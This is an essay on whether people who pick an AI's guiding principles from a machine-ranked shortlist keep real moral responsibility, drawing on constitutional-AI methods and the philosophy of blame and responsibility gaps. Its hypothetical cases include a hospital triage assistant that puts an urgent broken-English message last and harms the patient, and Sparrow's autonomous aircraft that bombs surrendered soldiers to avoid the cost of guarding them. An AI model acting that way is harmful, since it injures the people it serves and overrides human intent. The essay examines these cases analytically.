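# Does human selection of an AI's guiding principles preserve real moral responsibility?

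## How a person comes to choose an AI's principles from a machine's list

A guiding principle is a written statement of how an AI system should behave, such as "respect human autonomy" or "do not use offensive language". Developers use these statements to train, instruct or grade their systems, and they call a full set a constitution or a model specification. People still write most of them. *Who Writes the AI Constitution?* (McMullan and Frazier, 2026) reports that these writers are mainly employees of the companies that build the models, with some outside consultation, and that only Anthropic and OpenAI publish stand-alone documents of this kind.

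But a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, can also draft hundreds of candidate principles, then score and rank them, leaving a person to choose from the top of the list. If the AI later does harm by following the chosen principle, that person seems to be the one who should answer for it. Whether they are morally responsible in more than name depends on what their choice involved, which depends partly on how the list was made.

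### What a principle does to a model

Carlsmith (2026), in *Video and transcript of talk on writing AI constitutions*, minimally defines a constitution as "a description of the intended values and behavior for an AI system". Carlsmith works at Anthropic and helped write the constitution for its model, Claude. A developer can give a model the constitution as an instruction, but Carlsmith thinks its more important use is in creating and grading training data. Developers can also test a finished model against the constitution, or publish it so that outsiders know what the company intends.

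*Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) describes a small experiment that trained an open model on ten principles using Constitutional AI, a technique Anthropic researchers introduced in 2022. A language model answered 2,000 prompts that tend to provoke bad answers, criticised each answer against one randomly drawn principle, and rewrote it to meet the criticism. The researchers trained their model on the rewritten answers, then had it write two answers to each of 4,000 prompts. A separate language model judged which answer better fitted a randomly drawn principle, and the researchers used those verdicts to train their model a second time. With ten principles in the set, each would have guided roughly 200 rewrites and 400 verdicts, so a person who picks one principle for such a set is choosing a sentence that a machine will apply hundreds of times before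 the first user sees the result.

Claude has a comparable part in its own training. According to Anthropic, Claude uses the constitution to produce example conversations, suitable responses and rankings of responses, all of which can be used to train later versions. But a list of principles does not determine behaviour by itself. Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) found in *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* that two ways of applying the same list, a language model's overall judgement and a simple majority vote among the principles, agreed only 73% of the time.

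### From people's reasons to a ranked ten

The ten principles in that training experiment came from a system that Bell and colleagues at Duke University call Grounded Constitutional AI. It is meant to condense the views of potentially millions of people into a set of principles short enough to use. It starts from two sources. In a dataset called HelpSteer2, people compared two answers to the same prompt and wrote down why they preferred one. In the PRISM survey, people described in their own words what principles an AI should follow.

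The written reasons are included because many principles could explain the same preference. In HelpSteer2, one nonsense prompt reads "I have a flurk in my glooben!", and both answers politely asked what it meant. The annotator preferred the longer answer because the shorter one asked the user to rephrase "in English", which seemed dismissive. Without that explanation, a model might propose a principle favouring detail rather than one about tone.

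First, a language model drafts general principles by rewriting each reason and each survey answer as one or more of them. Some of the content can be lost in this step. In one worked example from Bell and colleagues, a survey respondent makes four requests: be friendly and uplifting, show nothing vile or unethical, remember past conversations, and always be respectful. The model produces three principles, none of them about respect.

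Next, the system groups the drafts. Software turns each draft into a string of numbers, called an embedding, so that drafts with similar meanings lie close together. The system merges drafts from HelpSteer2 that lie within a set distance of each other. For the survey, it uses a method meant to represent every sizeable body of opinion. This method assumes that a group should stand for at least three statements, so a view that only one or two people voiced is not guaranteed its own group.

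A language model then summarises the five drafts nearest the centre of a group in a single new sentence. No participant wrote or read that sentence.

Scoring and selection follow, with a different score for each source. For the HelpSteer2 principles, a language model goes back to the original comparisons and says which answer each principle favours, or that the principle is irrelevant. The score is

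score = correct predictions ÷ (relevant comparisons + 9).

The added 9 penalizes principles that seldom apply. A principle that applies to nine comparisons and predicts all nine correctly scores 9 ÷ 18, or 0.50. One that applies to 300 and predicts 200 correctly scores 200 ÷ 309, or about 0.65, so it ranks higher despite being wrong a third of the time. This is sensible for describing everyday preferences, but much less so for a rule about a rare emergency. Bell and colleagues added the survey partly because ordinary conversations under-represent safety. Survey principles have no comparisons to predict, so the system ranks them by how tightly the statements in each group cluster, as a rough stand-in for consensus.

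The top five from each source make up the final ten. They include "Avoid providing false or harmful information to anyone" and "Interact in a friendly, kind, and respectful manner", so respect did return to the list. The grouping stage had left 622 clusters in this run, so much of the raw draft material does not reach the finished set.

The researchers recruited 101 people online and showed 51 of them the new set of principles beside one from an older system. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) built that system, described in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, to work from preferences without written reasons. Of the 51 people, 41 personally preferred the new set and 10 preferred the older one. Forty said the new set should govern AI for the US population. On moral grounding, 43 favored the new set, 2 favored the older one, and 6 judged them tied.

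The other 50 people saw individual principles, three from each set, without knowing which set each came from. The advantage disappeared in their ratings, with no significant difference between the sets in whether people agreed with the principles, whether they thought them fit to govern AI, or how they rated them on six of seven qualities, such as clarity and feasibility. On the seventh, fairness, the older set scored higher, averaging 4.33 out of five against 4.08.

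Bell and colleagues conclude that a constitution is more than the sum of its parts, and the older set of principles suggests how that could be true. It is almost entirely about style, and a typical principle is "Use clear structure with paragraphs and elaboration". Nobody would object to that principle on its own, but only a reader who sees the whole set can notice that it contains nothing about harm or bias. All 70 written comments that mentioned safety, ethics or fairness favoured the new set. However, the older system had no access to the PRISM survey, so the result may owe more to asking people about their values than to the scoring. Both sets were also written by a machine, so the comparison cannot show how either would fare against a set written by people.

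The researchers caution that their metrics "are applied to principles that stakeholders have never actually seen" and should not be read as expressions of support. The system only produces candidate principles and has no procedure for ratifying them. The researchers say that before training a model on such a set, a developer should check with the people affected that it reflects their values.

### What the other processes rank

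Inverse Constitutional AI, the older system, also ranks principles by machine. A language model proposes principles that might explain each recorded preference, software groups them, and the system keeps one at random from each group. It then ranks these by how many of the original choices each predicts correctly minus how many it predicts wrongly, and keeps the top few. Findeis and colleagues tested the system on a small dataset that rewarded truthful, helpful and polite answers, then flipped every label so that it rewarded false, useless and rude ones. In both versions, the system's principles often closely matched the rules behind the data. This result serves their goal of exposing hidden biases in data, but it also means that a person choosing an AI's principles will find at the top of the list whichever ones best fit past choices, good or bad.

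*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) has a similar name and also yields a ranking, but it uses a different kind of process. The researchers asked 1,002 US adults to write statements about how a chatbot should behave and to vote on each other's. They supplied 21 statements to start with. After they removed duplicates, nonsense and things the training could not deliver, 275 statements remained, which they ranked by "group-aware consensus". This method sorts voters into opinion groups by how they voted, estimates the share of each group that agrees with a statement, and multiplies the shares, which favours broad support over lopsided support. With two groups, as in this study, a statement that wins 70% of both scores 0.49, while one that wins 90% of one and 50% of the other scores 0.45.

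So a computer did the calculations, but people wrote the statements and cast the 38,252 votes. No language model drafted or judged anything on the list. The researchers made the final selection. They stopped at 95 distinct ideas to match the number in Anthropic's existing constitution, merged overlapping statements by hand, and reworded each one as an instruction to "choose the response that" is more respectful, more honest and so on. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that each of these steps gave them discretion over what counted as the public's view.

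A language model had a larger part in a public-input exercise that OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked four possible answers to each of a series of prompts and explained their rankings. A reasoning model called the Model Spec Ranker ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, OpenAI's document of intended behaviour. Its rankings matched the participants' about 80% of the time. OpenAI then tried two methods of finding changes to the Spec that would reduce the disagreement. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed changes, tested them with the Ranker and selected those that improved agreement. In the other, a researcher read the responses and proposed changes, and a reasoning model checked whether the participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want a model to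 heed indirect signs of suicidal intent, but the automated method missed this.

Here, a machine ranked answers and selected among proposed principles. OpenAI's staff then reworked the proposals in an internal review, adopting some, deferring others and rejecting others. They did not take the final wording back to the participants, and the company concedes that its interpretation may not match what they meant. It also concedes that a process with many automated parts may lack legitimacy because people find such parts harder to interpret.

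Claude models contributed to Claude's constitution of January 2026, but Anthropic's account of how it was written does not mention a machine ranking principles. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) lists "several Claude models" among its authors, alongside Anthropic staff and many other contributors, and says that current Claude models give feedback on the text. Anthropic's announcement also mentions input from earlier versions of Claude and from outside experts. Anthropic does not say how much of the wording came from a model. Its previous constitution was a list of separate principles, which a scoring system can produce and sort, but the new one explains its reasons over some eighty pages and would be hard to divide into items for a machine to rank.

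### Author, editor, selector, ratifier

People can have four roles in setting the principles an AI follows. An author decides what a principle says. An editor changes, merges or deletes principles that another person or a machine has drafted. A selector chooses from a shortlist of candidates that a machine has produced, scored and ranked. A ratifier accepts or rejects a finished set on behalf of the people it will affect. One person may have several of these roles, and some roles may go unfilled.

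| Process | Author | Editor | Selector | Ratifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Constitutional AI, Bell and colleagues | A language model, working from people's reasons and values | Nobody | Nobody: the top scores go in | Nobody yet; the researchers ask for one |
| Inverse Constitutional AI, Findeis and colleagues | A language model, working from people's preferences | Optional: the result is open to editing | Nobody: the top scores go in | Nobody |
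| Collective Constitutional AI, Huang and colleagues | Members of the public, with some statements from researchers | The researchers | No machine shortlist: public votes and the researchers' cut-off | Nobody |
| Model Spec exercise, OpenAI | A reasoning model or a researcher | The research team | Internal reviewers | OpenAI, without the participants |
| Claude's constitution, Askell and colleagues | Anthropic staff, with contributions from Claude models | Anthropic staff | No shortlist | Anthropic |

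The selector's column has the least in it. In the two systems with the most complete machine ranking, nobody chooses, and OpenAI's reviewers did much more than choose, since the wording was still changing as they deliberated. Having a person simply pick from a machine's ranked shortlist would be a small step beyond these processes. The Duke system would only need more candidates and a committee to make the final choice.

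In a hypothetical case, a hospital wants an AI assistant to sort patients' messages so that staff know which to answer first. A language model drafts 1,000 candidate principles for the assistant, scores them and gives the hospital's ethics committee a ranked list of ten. The committee chooses the top-ranked principle, which favours serving more patients per hour.

The assistant follows the principle and moves up the messages that staff can deal with quickly. Some weeks later, a patient writes in broken English about an urgent problem. Staff would need time to understand the message, so the assistant puts it last, and the patient is harmed before anyone replies.

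The committee selected the principle and also ratified it by adopting it for the hospital. Its members wrote none of the ten candidates and changed no wording. They never saw the other 990, one of which may well have put urgency first. The procedure did not stop them from asking for more candidates, adding an exception for emergencies or sending the whole list back.

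## What moral responsibility requires of a chooser

The hospital's committee helped cause the patient's harm, but so did the language model that drafted the principle, the software that scored it and the staff on duty that day. Helping to cause something is not enough for blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* gives the example of someone who flips a switch and sets off an explosion they had no reason to expect. It is doubtful that they are to blame for it. A person is morally responsible for something when their relation to it makes it appropriate for others to blame or praise them for it.

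"Responsibility" can also mean role responsibility, a duty that comes with a position. The committee's members had a responsibility to review the assistant's principles before any patient wrote in, and they would have had it even if nobody had come to harm. Legal responsibility is liability under the law, which can differ from what a person morally deserves. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) describes an emotionally disturbed man who is compelled to kill by a mild provocation. Criminal law compares him with a reasonable person and convicts him of murder, but he might deserve less moral blame because he could do little to stop himself. Similarly, a signature on the hospital's approval form may establish who is legally liable but not who deserves blame.

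Desert separates real responsibility from responsibility in name. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) takes the strongest sense of desert from the philosopher Derk Pereboom. In this sense, people deserve blame just because they did something while understanding its moral status, not because blaming them does some good. Putting a committee's name on a form might make its members more careful even if none of them would deserve blame in this sense. Pereboom thinks that nobody ever does. If he is right, the selector never had this kind of responsibility, so a machine's shortlist cannot take it away.

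### Control

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient. The control condition requires that an act depend in the right way on the agent's own response to reasons. The knowledge condition requires that the agent know what they are doing and what may result, or be at fault for not knowing.

The most influential account of control based on reasons comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's book *Responsibility and Control* (1998). They hold that people control an action in the way responsibility requires when it comes from their own "moderately reasons-responsive mechanism". A mechanism here is the process that leads to the action, such as deliberation or habit. It is the agent's own if they have taken responsibility for it, which is meant to exclude processes that someone else has implanted by brainwashing. As Todd and Tognazzini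 (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, set out the account, moderate responsiveness has two parts:

- **Regular receptivity.** There are possible situations in which the same kind of process is at work, the agent has sufficient reason to act differently, and the agent recognises that reason. These situations form an understandable pattern, and some of the reasons are moral ones.
- **Weak reactivity.** In at least one such situation, the agent acts differently because of the reason.

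The pattern matters because a single sensible reaction could be a fluke. Todd and Tognazzini imagine someone who buys a concert ticket for $50 and would see that $5 million was too much to pay, but not that $6 million was. Without some explanation for this, we should doubt that the buyer is responsible for the purchase at all.

We can test each member of the hospital committee by imagining a different principle at the top of the list, such as "answer wealthy patients first", while keeping the way they decide the same. If a member would have noticed the problem and voted for something else, and would also have objected to anything worse, their decision process responds to reasons. If they would have approved whatever came first, the process responds only to rank, and their vote fails the control condition.

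Many real reviewers probably fall between the two, and would catch an outrageous principle but miss a subtly bad one. Fischer and Ravizza do not require perfect receptivity, so such a reviewer may pass their test. Todd and Tognazzini think this makes the test too easy. In their example, Tony slaps you to amuse a friend. He can see that anyone else's pain is a reason not to slap them, but he cannot see this about yours. The process behind his action responds to reasons in general, yet it seems unfair to blame him for ignoring a reason he could not recognise. One repair they consider would also require the agent to be able to recognise the reason that actually counted against the act.

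Even with this addition, the hospital committee probably meets the control condition if it discussed the principle at all. Being unable to see a reason is different from failing to look for it, and members of a hospital ethics committee know that some urgent messages take a long time to understand. A committee of software engineers who had never dealt with patients would have a better excuse.

### Knowledge and culpable ignorance

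The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) illustrates the knowledge condition with an example. John presses a button on a wall, which starts a treadmill Mary is standing on, and she falls and breaks her arm. To be blameworthy, it seems, John must be aware of what he is doing, its moral significance, its likely consequences and his alternatives. He has an excuse if he thought the button was a light switch.

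The committee's members knew they were adopting a rule for sorting messages, but they may not have realized that a message could be both urgent and slow to deal with. Philosophers disagree about how specific the members' foresight would have to be for them to be responsible. Some think John is responsible for Mary's broken arm only if he believed she might break it, while others think it is enough that he believed someone might get hurt. Many require only that he could reasonably have foreseen the injury.

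Ignorance usually doesn't excuse people when it is their own fault. John's might be his own fault if he threw away the instruction booklet or walked past a sign reading "Caution: activates treadmill". The philosopher Holly Smith uses the term "benighting act" for something a person does or fails to do that leaves them without a belief they needed. The committee's benighting acts might include not asking how the software scored the principles, or not testing the top-scoring one on a sample of old messages.

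Michael Zimmerman, Gideon Rosen and Neil Levy hold that people are to blame for a benighting act only if they knew at the time that they were doing wrong, or if their ignorance of this resulted from an earlier wrong they did knowingly. This view, called volitionism, would excuse most careless committees, because few members ever think they ought to ask how the ranking works and then decide not to.

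Rudy, in *A capacitarian account of culpable ignorance*, argues that volitionists understand control too narrowly, and bases culpability on a person's capacities instead. Roughly, John is at fault if he could and should have realised what the button did. A third group, the attributionists, treat ignorance as culpable whenever it comes from a lack of moral concern. A committee that never thought to ask about urgent messages could be at fault on either the capacitarian or the attributionist view.

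A common objection to requiring conscious awareness of wrongdoing is that people could escape blame by not thinking about what they do. Volitionists, who defend this requirement, can reply that blameworthiness is rarer than we suppose, so the objection does not refute them. Still, failing to consider whether a choice was wrong is a weak excuse for committee members whose job was to consider it.

### Three senses of responsibility

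Even a person who meets both conditions might be responsible for different things, and in different ways. Gary Watson distinguished attributability from accountability, and David Shoemaker added answerability. An act is attributable to someone when it expresses their values. They are answerable for it when others can ask them for their reasons. They are accountable for it when others may blame, praise or sanction them. Watson thinks accountability can require more than attributability, because demanding something of people and treating them badly when they fall short raises questions of fairness.

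Suppose the committee adopted the principle about serving more patients per hour only because it ranked first. That choice expresses trust in the ranking, not a belief that speed matters more than urgency, so a preference for speed is not attributable to the members. They are still answerable, since the patient can ask why they adopted the principle, although they can say little about its merits. They are plausibly also accountable, because approving a rule for sick people without discussing it shows too little regard for them.

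Now suppose the members debated the principle for hours and concluded that shorter queues would help the most patients. They also relied on the supplier's false but credible assurance that the assistant would pick out emergencies separately. The preference for speed is then their own and they can explain it, but blaming them for the harm to the patient may be unfair.

Attributionists reject Watson's extra requirements and hold people accountable for any act that reflects their judgements about what matters. They could still excuse the second committee, since believing a credible assurance need not express any disregard for patients. But distinguishing answerability from accountability still matters because, as Da Silva (2024) observes in *Responsibility Gaps*, someone may be able to explain a harm without anyone being to blame for it. A hospital that can always produce a committee member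 to give reasons has secured answerability, but perhaps not accountability.

### "We could only choose from the list"

The committee might object that a shortlist of ten left it no real alternative. Its argument would run as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for a choice only if they could have chosen otherwise.
2. The machine's shortlist left the committee unable to choose otherwise.
3. Therefore, the committee is not morally responsible for its choice.

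Premise 2 is false in the original case because the committee could have picked one of the nine other principles on the list or sent all ten back. The premise is more plausible if we change the case so that all ten principles favour speed in slightly different words and the hospital's rules oblige the committee to pick one.

Premise 1 would still be open to dispute. Frankfurt (1969), in *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility*, called it the principle of alternate possibilities and argued that it is false. In one of his examples, a man named Jones decides to do something for his own reasons. Someone then threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does exactly that. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his original decision. Frankfurt thinks Jones is as responsible as he would have been without the threat, because the threat doesn't explain what he did. If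 fear alone had moved him, he would have had an excuse.

Because a threatened man can arguably still defy the threat and accept the penalty, Frankfurt describes a second case. In it, Black will intervene if Jones is about to decide against Black's wishes. Jones decides as Black wants, so Black does nothing.

Suppose a programmer has similarly hidden code in the hospital's assistant that will restore the top-ranked principle if the committee chooses any other. The members choose the top-ranked principle for their own reasons, so the code never runs. They seem exactly as responsible as they would be without it.

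However, the hidden code only makes the result unavoidable, and the members could still have voted differently. John Locke's example of a man who willingly stays in a locked room because he is glad of the company has the same weakness. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that he could not have left, but he could have decided to try, and his decision is what we can hold him responsible for. To threaten premise 1, the device has to control the decision itself. In Fischer's version, a surgeon puts an implant in Jones's brain that will make him vote Republican if he shows any inclination to vote for the Democrat. Jones votes Republican on his own, and the implant stays idle.

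The main reply to such cases is a dilemma about the earlier sign the implant must use to predict Jones's decision. If the sign guarantees his decision, something settled the matter before he decided, and many defenders of premise 1 will deny that he is responsible. If the sign does not guarantee it, he could have decided otherwise. Frankfurt's allies have answered with more elaborate cases. Pereboom imagines a man who will cheat on his taxes unless a strong moral reason comes to mind, and a device that would make him cheat anyway if one did. No such reason comes to mind, and he cheats. He seems responsible, although he could not have decided against cheating without first having the thought that triggers the device. Critics dispute this case too, and there is still little consensus.

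Whether the committee has an excuse does not depend on who is right about premise 1. With the original list, the members could have chosen otherwise, so premise 1 gives them no excuse even if it is true. With the list of ten near-copies, Frankfurt would ask why they chose as they did. Members who favoured speed anyway cannot blame the list for their choice. Members who looked for a principle about urgency, found none and took the least bad option have at least a partial excuse, because the list explains what they did.

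Defenders of premise 1 ask anyone who assigns blame what the person should have done instead. In the original case, the committee could have added an exception for emergencies, but the members also had to know that they could do this. Levy argues that we can properly blame people only if they believed they had alternatives and understood the significance of those alternatives. Members who sincerely believed they had to adopt one of the ten unchanged might have some excuse, even though the rules did not require this. A list designed to steer the members' reasoning raises the separate problem of manipulation.

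### Tracing a careless approval to an earlier decision

People are sometimes responsible for what they do while they lack control, because they had control earlier. Philosophers call this tracing. In *The Truth about Tracing*, Fischer and Tognazzini (2009) give the example of Dan, who gets drunk at a party and runs over a pedestrian while driving home. His reflexes are so impaired that he cannot avoid it. We still blame him, because he was in control when he started drinking and should have known where it might lead.

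Suppose the committee has forty items to approve in an afternoon, and its members are approving everything by the time they reach the assistant. Their vote on the principle may fail the control condition. But months earlier, with time to think, they agreed to a schedule that allowed three minutes per item. We could trace their responsibility for the vote back to that decision, or to the decision to have a machine draw up the list.

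Vargas (2005), in *The Trouble with Tracing*, objects that the earlier person often fails the knowledge condition. His best-known example is Jeff, who at fifteen turns himself into a jerk because he thinks girls like jerks. Decades later, as a manager, he lays off staff cruelly and without a thought. He seems blameworthy, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas concludes that we must give up tracing, revise the knowledge condition or accept that people are responsible less often than we think. Like Jeff, members who agreed to a three-minute limit could not have foreseen the result, in their case that an assistant would put one patient's message last.

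Fischer and Tognazzini reply that Jeff did not need to foresee anything so specific. He could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly, and that is enough. They also doubt that he lacked control when he fired his staff, since even a thoughtless habit can respond to reasons. The tired committee may also have had control, if an openly cruel principle would still have made it pay attention.

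Their reply seems right for Jeff, but it needs a limit. Anyone who adopts a procedure can foresee that something may go wrong, and that foresight cannot make them responsible for everything that does. The foreseeable harm should at least be of the kind that made the decision careless. The committee's decision to hold three-minute reviews meets that standard, because the members could have foreseen that such short reviews would let through a principle dangerous to some patients, and one did get through. It is harder to say the same of the decision to use a machine's list, which is careless only if the members had reason to distrust the list or to expect that they would not check it.

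Some philosophers think tracing is unnecessary. *In Defense of Tracing* (Flummer, 2016) describes Matt King's argument that recklessness or negligence fully explains the agent's responsibility in these cases. On that view, we would blame the committee for negligence without having to find an earlier moment when it was in full control.

### Degrees and shares

Control varies by degree, since a threat or a compulsion can be mild, overwhelming or anything in between. Blameworthiness may vary too, so asking only whether responsibility is preserved or lost when a machine draws up the list may overlook partial responsibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* report the philosopher Gunnar Björnsson's view that a slaveholder in the ancient world was less blameworthy than a contemporary one would be, because his society made it harder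 for him to show proper moral concern. If difficulty lessens blame, a committee with an opaque ranking and little time is less blameworthy than one with a clear explanation and ample time, even if both approve the same principle.

How much harm people are responsible for is a different matter from how blameworthy they are. Suppose the committees at two hospitals adopt the speed principle equally carelessly, but only one hospital receives an urgent message in broken English. Only that hospital's committee can be responsible for harming a patient. Philosophers disagree about whether it is also more blameworthy. Those who reject moral luck, the idea that chance can change what a person deserves, would say the two committees are equally to blame.

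Several people can also share responsibility for an outcome without each being less responsible. Christopher Kutz discusses the Allied bombing of Dresden in the Second World War, in which far more aircraft took part than were needed to destroy the city, so each pilot could say that his own bombs made no difference. Kutz argues that we should judge the pilots by their intention to take part in the raid, not by what each one's bombs added. On this view, a committee member cannot escape blame by pointing out that the principle would have passed without their vote, and the supplier's fault does not automatically reduce the committee's. But Sara Bernstein and Carolina Sartorio suggest that adding more causes can reduce the degree to which each person caused an outcome, and with it their responsibility.

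Voting can make it hard to find enough responsibility to share. Da Silva discusses a case from Philip Pettit in which a three-member committee decides on a pay cut by voting separately on three issues. The hospital committee could work in the same way, adopting a principle only if a majority answers yes to each of three questions:

| | Is it clear? | Does it help most patients? | Is it safe in emergencies? | Would this member adopt it? |
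|---|---|---|---|---|
| Member A | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Member B | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Member C | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | |

The committee adopts the principle even though every member opposes it. Da Silva treats such votes as possible responsibility gaps, in which the harm seems to warrant more blame than anyone can fairly bear. Each member can truthfully tell the patient that they opposed the principle. But if they knew how the votes would be combined and could have asked for a final vote on the principle as a whole, they may be responsible for not asking.

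## The responsibility gap, and whether choosing principles closes it

A committee's vote can leave a responsibility gap even when no machine is involved. Da Silva defines a gap as a mismatch between how much responsibility we can assign for a harm under leading theories and how much we strongly feel somebody should bear. A storm that destroys a house leaves no gap, because on reflection nobody expects a person to answer for it. A gap can exist even when some people are responsible, if the total blame they deserve is much less than the harm seems to warrant.

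Da Silva reports a test from the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich that fits machines well. A responsibility gap exists when something with only minimal agency acts and nobody is responsible for the act, but a human who had done the same would have been responsible. A nurse who put an urgent message last because the patient's English was poor would plainly be to blame. The hospital's assistant did the same, and we can't sensibly blame software. So there is a gap unless the committee or somebody else is responsible for what the assistant did.

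### How a learning machine could leave nobody to blame

The claim that AI creates such gaps goes back to Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*. He starts with ordinary objects. If you burn down your house while using a candle properly, you are responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The operating manual, which for a candle is just common knowledge, gives the user control by describing what the object will do. Learning machines upset this arrangement, because no manual can describe behaviour that the machine has yet to acquire. The argument runs as follows:

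1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires being able to predict it.
2. Some learning machines do things that their makers and users can neither predict nor control.
3. Nobody else is a suitable candidate for responsibility.
4. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those things.

Most of the paper defends premise 2. One example is a lift system that learns a building's traffic by trial and error. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer might be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but not what the lifts will do on a particular afternoon. Errors are part of how such a system learns. Matthias adds that statistics do not help, since knowing that 97% of lifts perform close to their best does not rule out a particular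 mistake.

He describes the loss of control as gradual. A programmer who writes every line of a program can find and fix every error. With an expert system, which stores its knowledge as explicit rules, she no longer decides the order in which the program uses them, but she can still read and correct each one. A neural network contains no rules to read, only a large table of numbers, so she has to infer what it has learned by testing it. If the network goes on learning while in use, her earlier test results go out of date.

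Guiding principles give the committee back a readable rule, but not the programmer's control over what follows from it. The committee can read "Serve more patients per hour" and strike it out if it is wrong, as it could with a rule in an expert system. But an expert system's rule is part of the program, whereas a developer uses the principle to train or instruct a neural network. How the principle affects the network is as hard to inspect as ever.

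Choosing principles avoids one of Matthias's objections to human oversight. He discusses software that diagnoses lung cancer in places with no experienced pathologist. Requiring an expert to check every diagnosis would defeat the purpose, because a clinic with such an expert would not need the software. Someone choosing a principle has to review only that principle, which is practical for a clinic, but it means nobody looks at the individual decisions.

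Matthias says little about whether the machine itself could be responsible. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, takes up that question for weapons. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have surrendered, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding them would cost too much, and considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. In any case, a system that learns and makes its own choices may not choose what they intended.
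- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending the weapon out. But if the weapon really selects its own targets, blaming the officer means blaming him for decisions he did not control.
- The machine is a fit object of blame only if we could punish it, and punishment requires a kind of suffering that would move us as a person's does.

Sparrow holds that a war is just only if somebody can justly bear responsibility for the deaths in it, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

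He also doubts that giving a human the final decision removes the problem. A fighter pilot may rely on a computer that turns radar signals into icons marked friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but bases that decision on the computer's judgements, and if an icon is wrong, it is unclear that the pilot is responsible for the result. The hospital's committee is in much the same position, because it made the final decision on the principle after a machine had determined which principles it would see.

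### Four things that can go missing

Matthias and Sparrow focus mainly on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (2021), Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that AI can also undermine three other kinds of responsibility.

A culpability gap arises when people who contribute to a harm have a legitimate excuse because none of them could reasonably have predicted or prevented it. One example is a road crash involving a self-driving system that depends on a driver, a car maker, several software companies, a regulator and data from thousands of other drivers.

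In a moral accountability gap, people become less able to explain their actions to one another, as when a doctor cannot tell a patient why an AI system reached a diagnosis. Despite the name, it is closer to a gap in what Shoemaker calls answerability than to a gap in liability to blame.

A public accountability gap arises when citizens cannot get an explanation that a public body owes them. For example, some US states hired private contractors to automate decisions about welfare benefits, and when the systems made mistakes, the contractors could not or would not explain why.

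The active responsibility gap exists when the people who design or use a system do not recognise their duty to prevent future harm, or recognise it but lack the skill or motivation to act on it. One example is a technology manager who sincerely believes it is not her job to protect the public from her product's side effects.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci acknowledge that bureaucracies and companies produced such gaps long before AI. Da Silva objects that grouping the four gaps together invites confusion, because they have different causes and remedies. For example, a hospital could publish a complete explanation of how its assistant works and still have nobody to blame when it causes harm. He would reserve the term "responsibility gap" for the mismatch between theory and intuition. Whatever we call the four problems, he seems right that they need different remedies, so the people who choose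 an AI's principles might solve one without affecting the others.

### Critics who deny that there is a gap

*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a handbook chapter, rejects premise 1. Suppose a man with epilepsy has a seizure while driving and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but he is responsible because he chose to drive knowing that he might have one. Similarly, the owner of a self-driving car cannot know when it will hit somebody, but knows that cars sometimes hit cyclists. The chapter also uses Sparrow's comparison between autonomous weapons and child soldiers against him. Sparrow thinks that when a child soldier kills civilians, the child is not responsible and the officer does not control the child. The chapter replies that we would still hold the officer responsible for giving a child a gun.

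This shows that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm, much as tracing does in the case of the drunk driver. Even on the chapter's account, a gap may remain where nobody could have foreseen the consequences. Matthias could also accept much of the objection. He says in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts without advertising their dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift does. His critics have to show that blame for taking a risk extends to the resulting harm, which is easier when the possibility of that harm is what made the risk unreasonable.

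Other critics reject premise 3 and say that there are plenty of candidates for responsibility. When many people contribute to a harm, it can be hard to tell who is responsible for what, which is known as the problem of many hands. The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, after a crew member went to sleep and left its doors open. Nobody had checked the doors, and the ship's designers had made it unstable. The handbook chapter says that several people were morally responsible for these deaths and that we only have trouble working out their shares. *Uncovering the gap* (2025) argues that gaps involving AI reduce either to this problem or to the question of whether groups can be responsible as groups. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, similarly answers Sparrow that the military chain of command distributes responsibility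 among the people in it. Maximilian Kiener goes further in *AI and Responsibility* (2025), arguing that AI creates an abundance of responsibility rather than a shortage.

The problem of many hands can explain a responsibility gap only if the people involved did something wrong. In the hospital, the supplier may have tested the assistant badly and the committee may have skimmed the list, which would make the case like the ferry. But if they all took reasonable care, an investigation won't find a culprit. Even the ferry case is disputed. Da Silva cites it as a possible gap because the courts found nobody seriously enough at fault to penalise in proportion to the deaths.

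Daniel Tigard questions the focus on blame. According to Da Silva, Tigard thinks other practices, such as giving people reasons, can deal with some apparent gaps. Giving reasons would help a patient who mainly wants to know what happened, but not one who wants an apology from the person at fault.

Da Silva and Champagne read Peter Königs differently on whether responsibility gaps exist. Da Silva presents him as calling them a "philosophical mirage" because the harm comes from reckless or malicious developers and users. Champagne, in *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, takes him to accept that autonomous robots create gaps but to deny that we need to worry about them.

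### Critics who accept the gap but not the alarm

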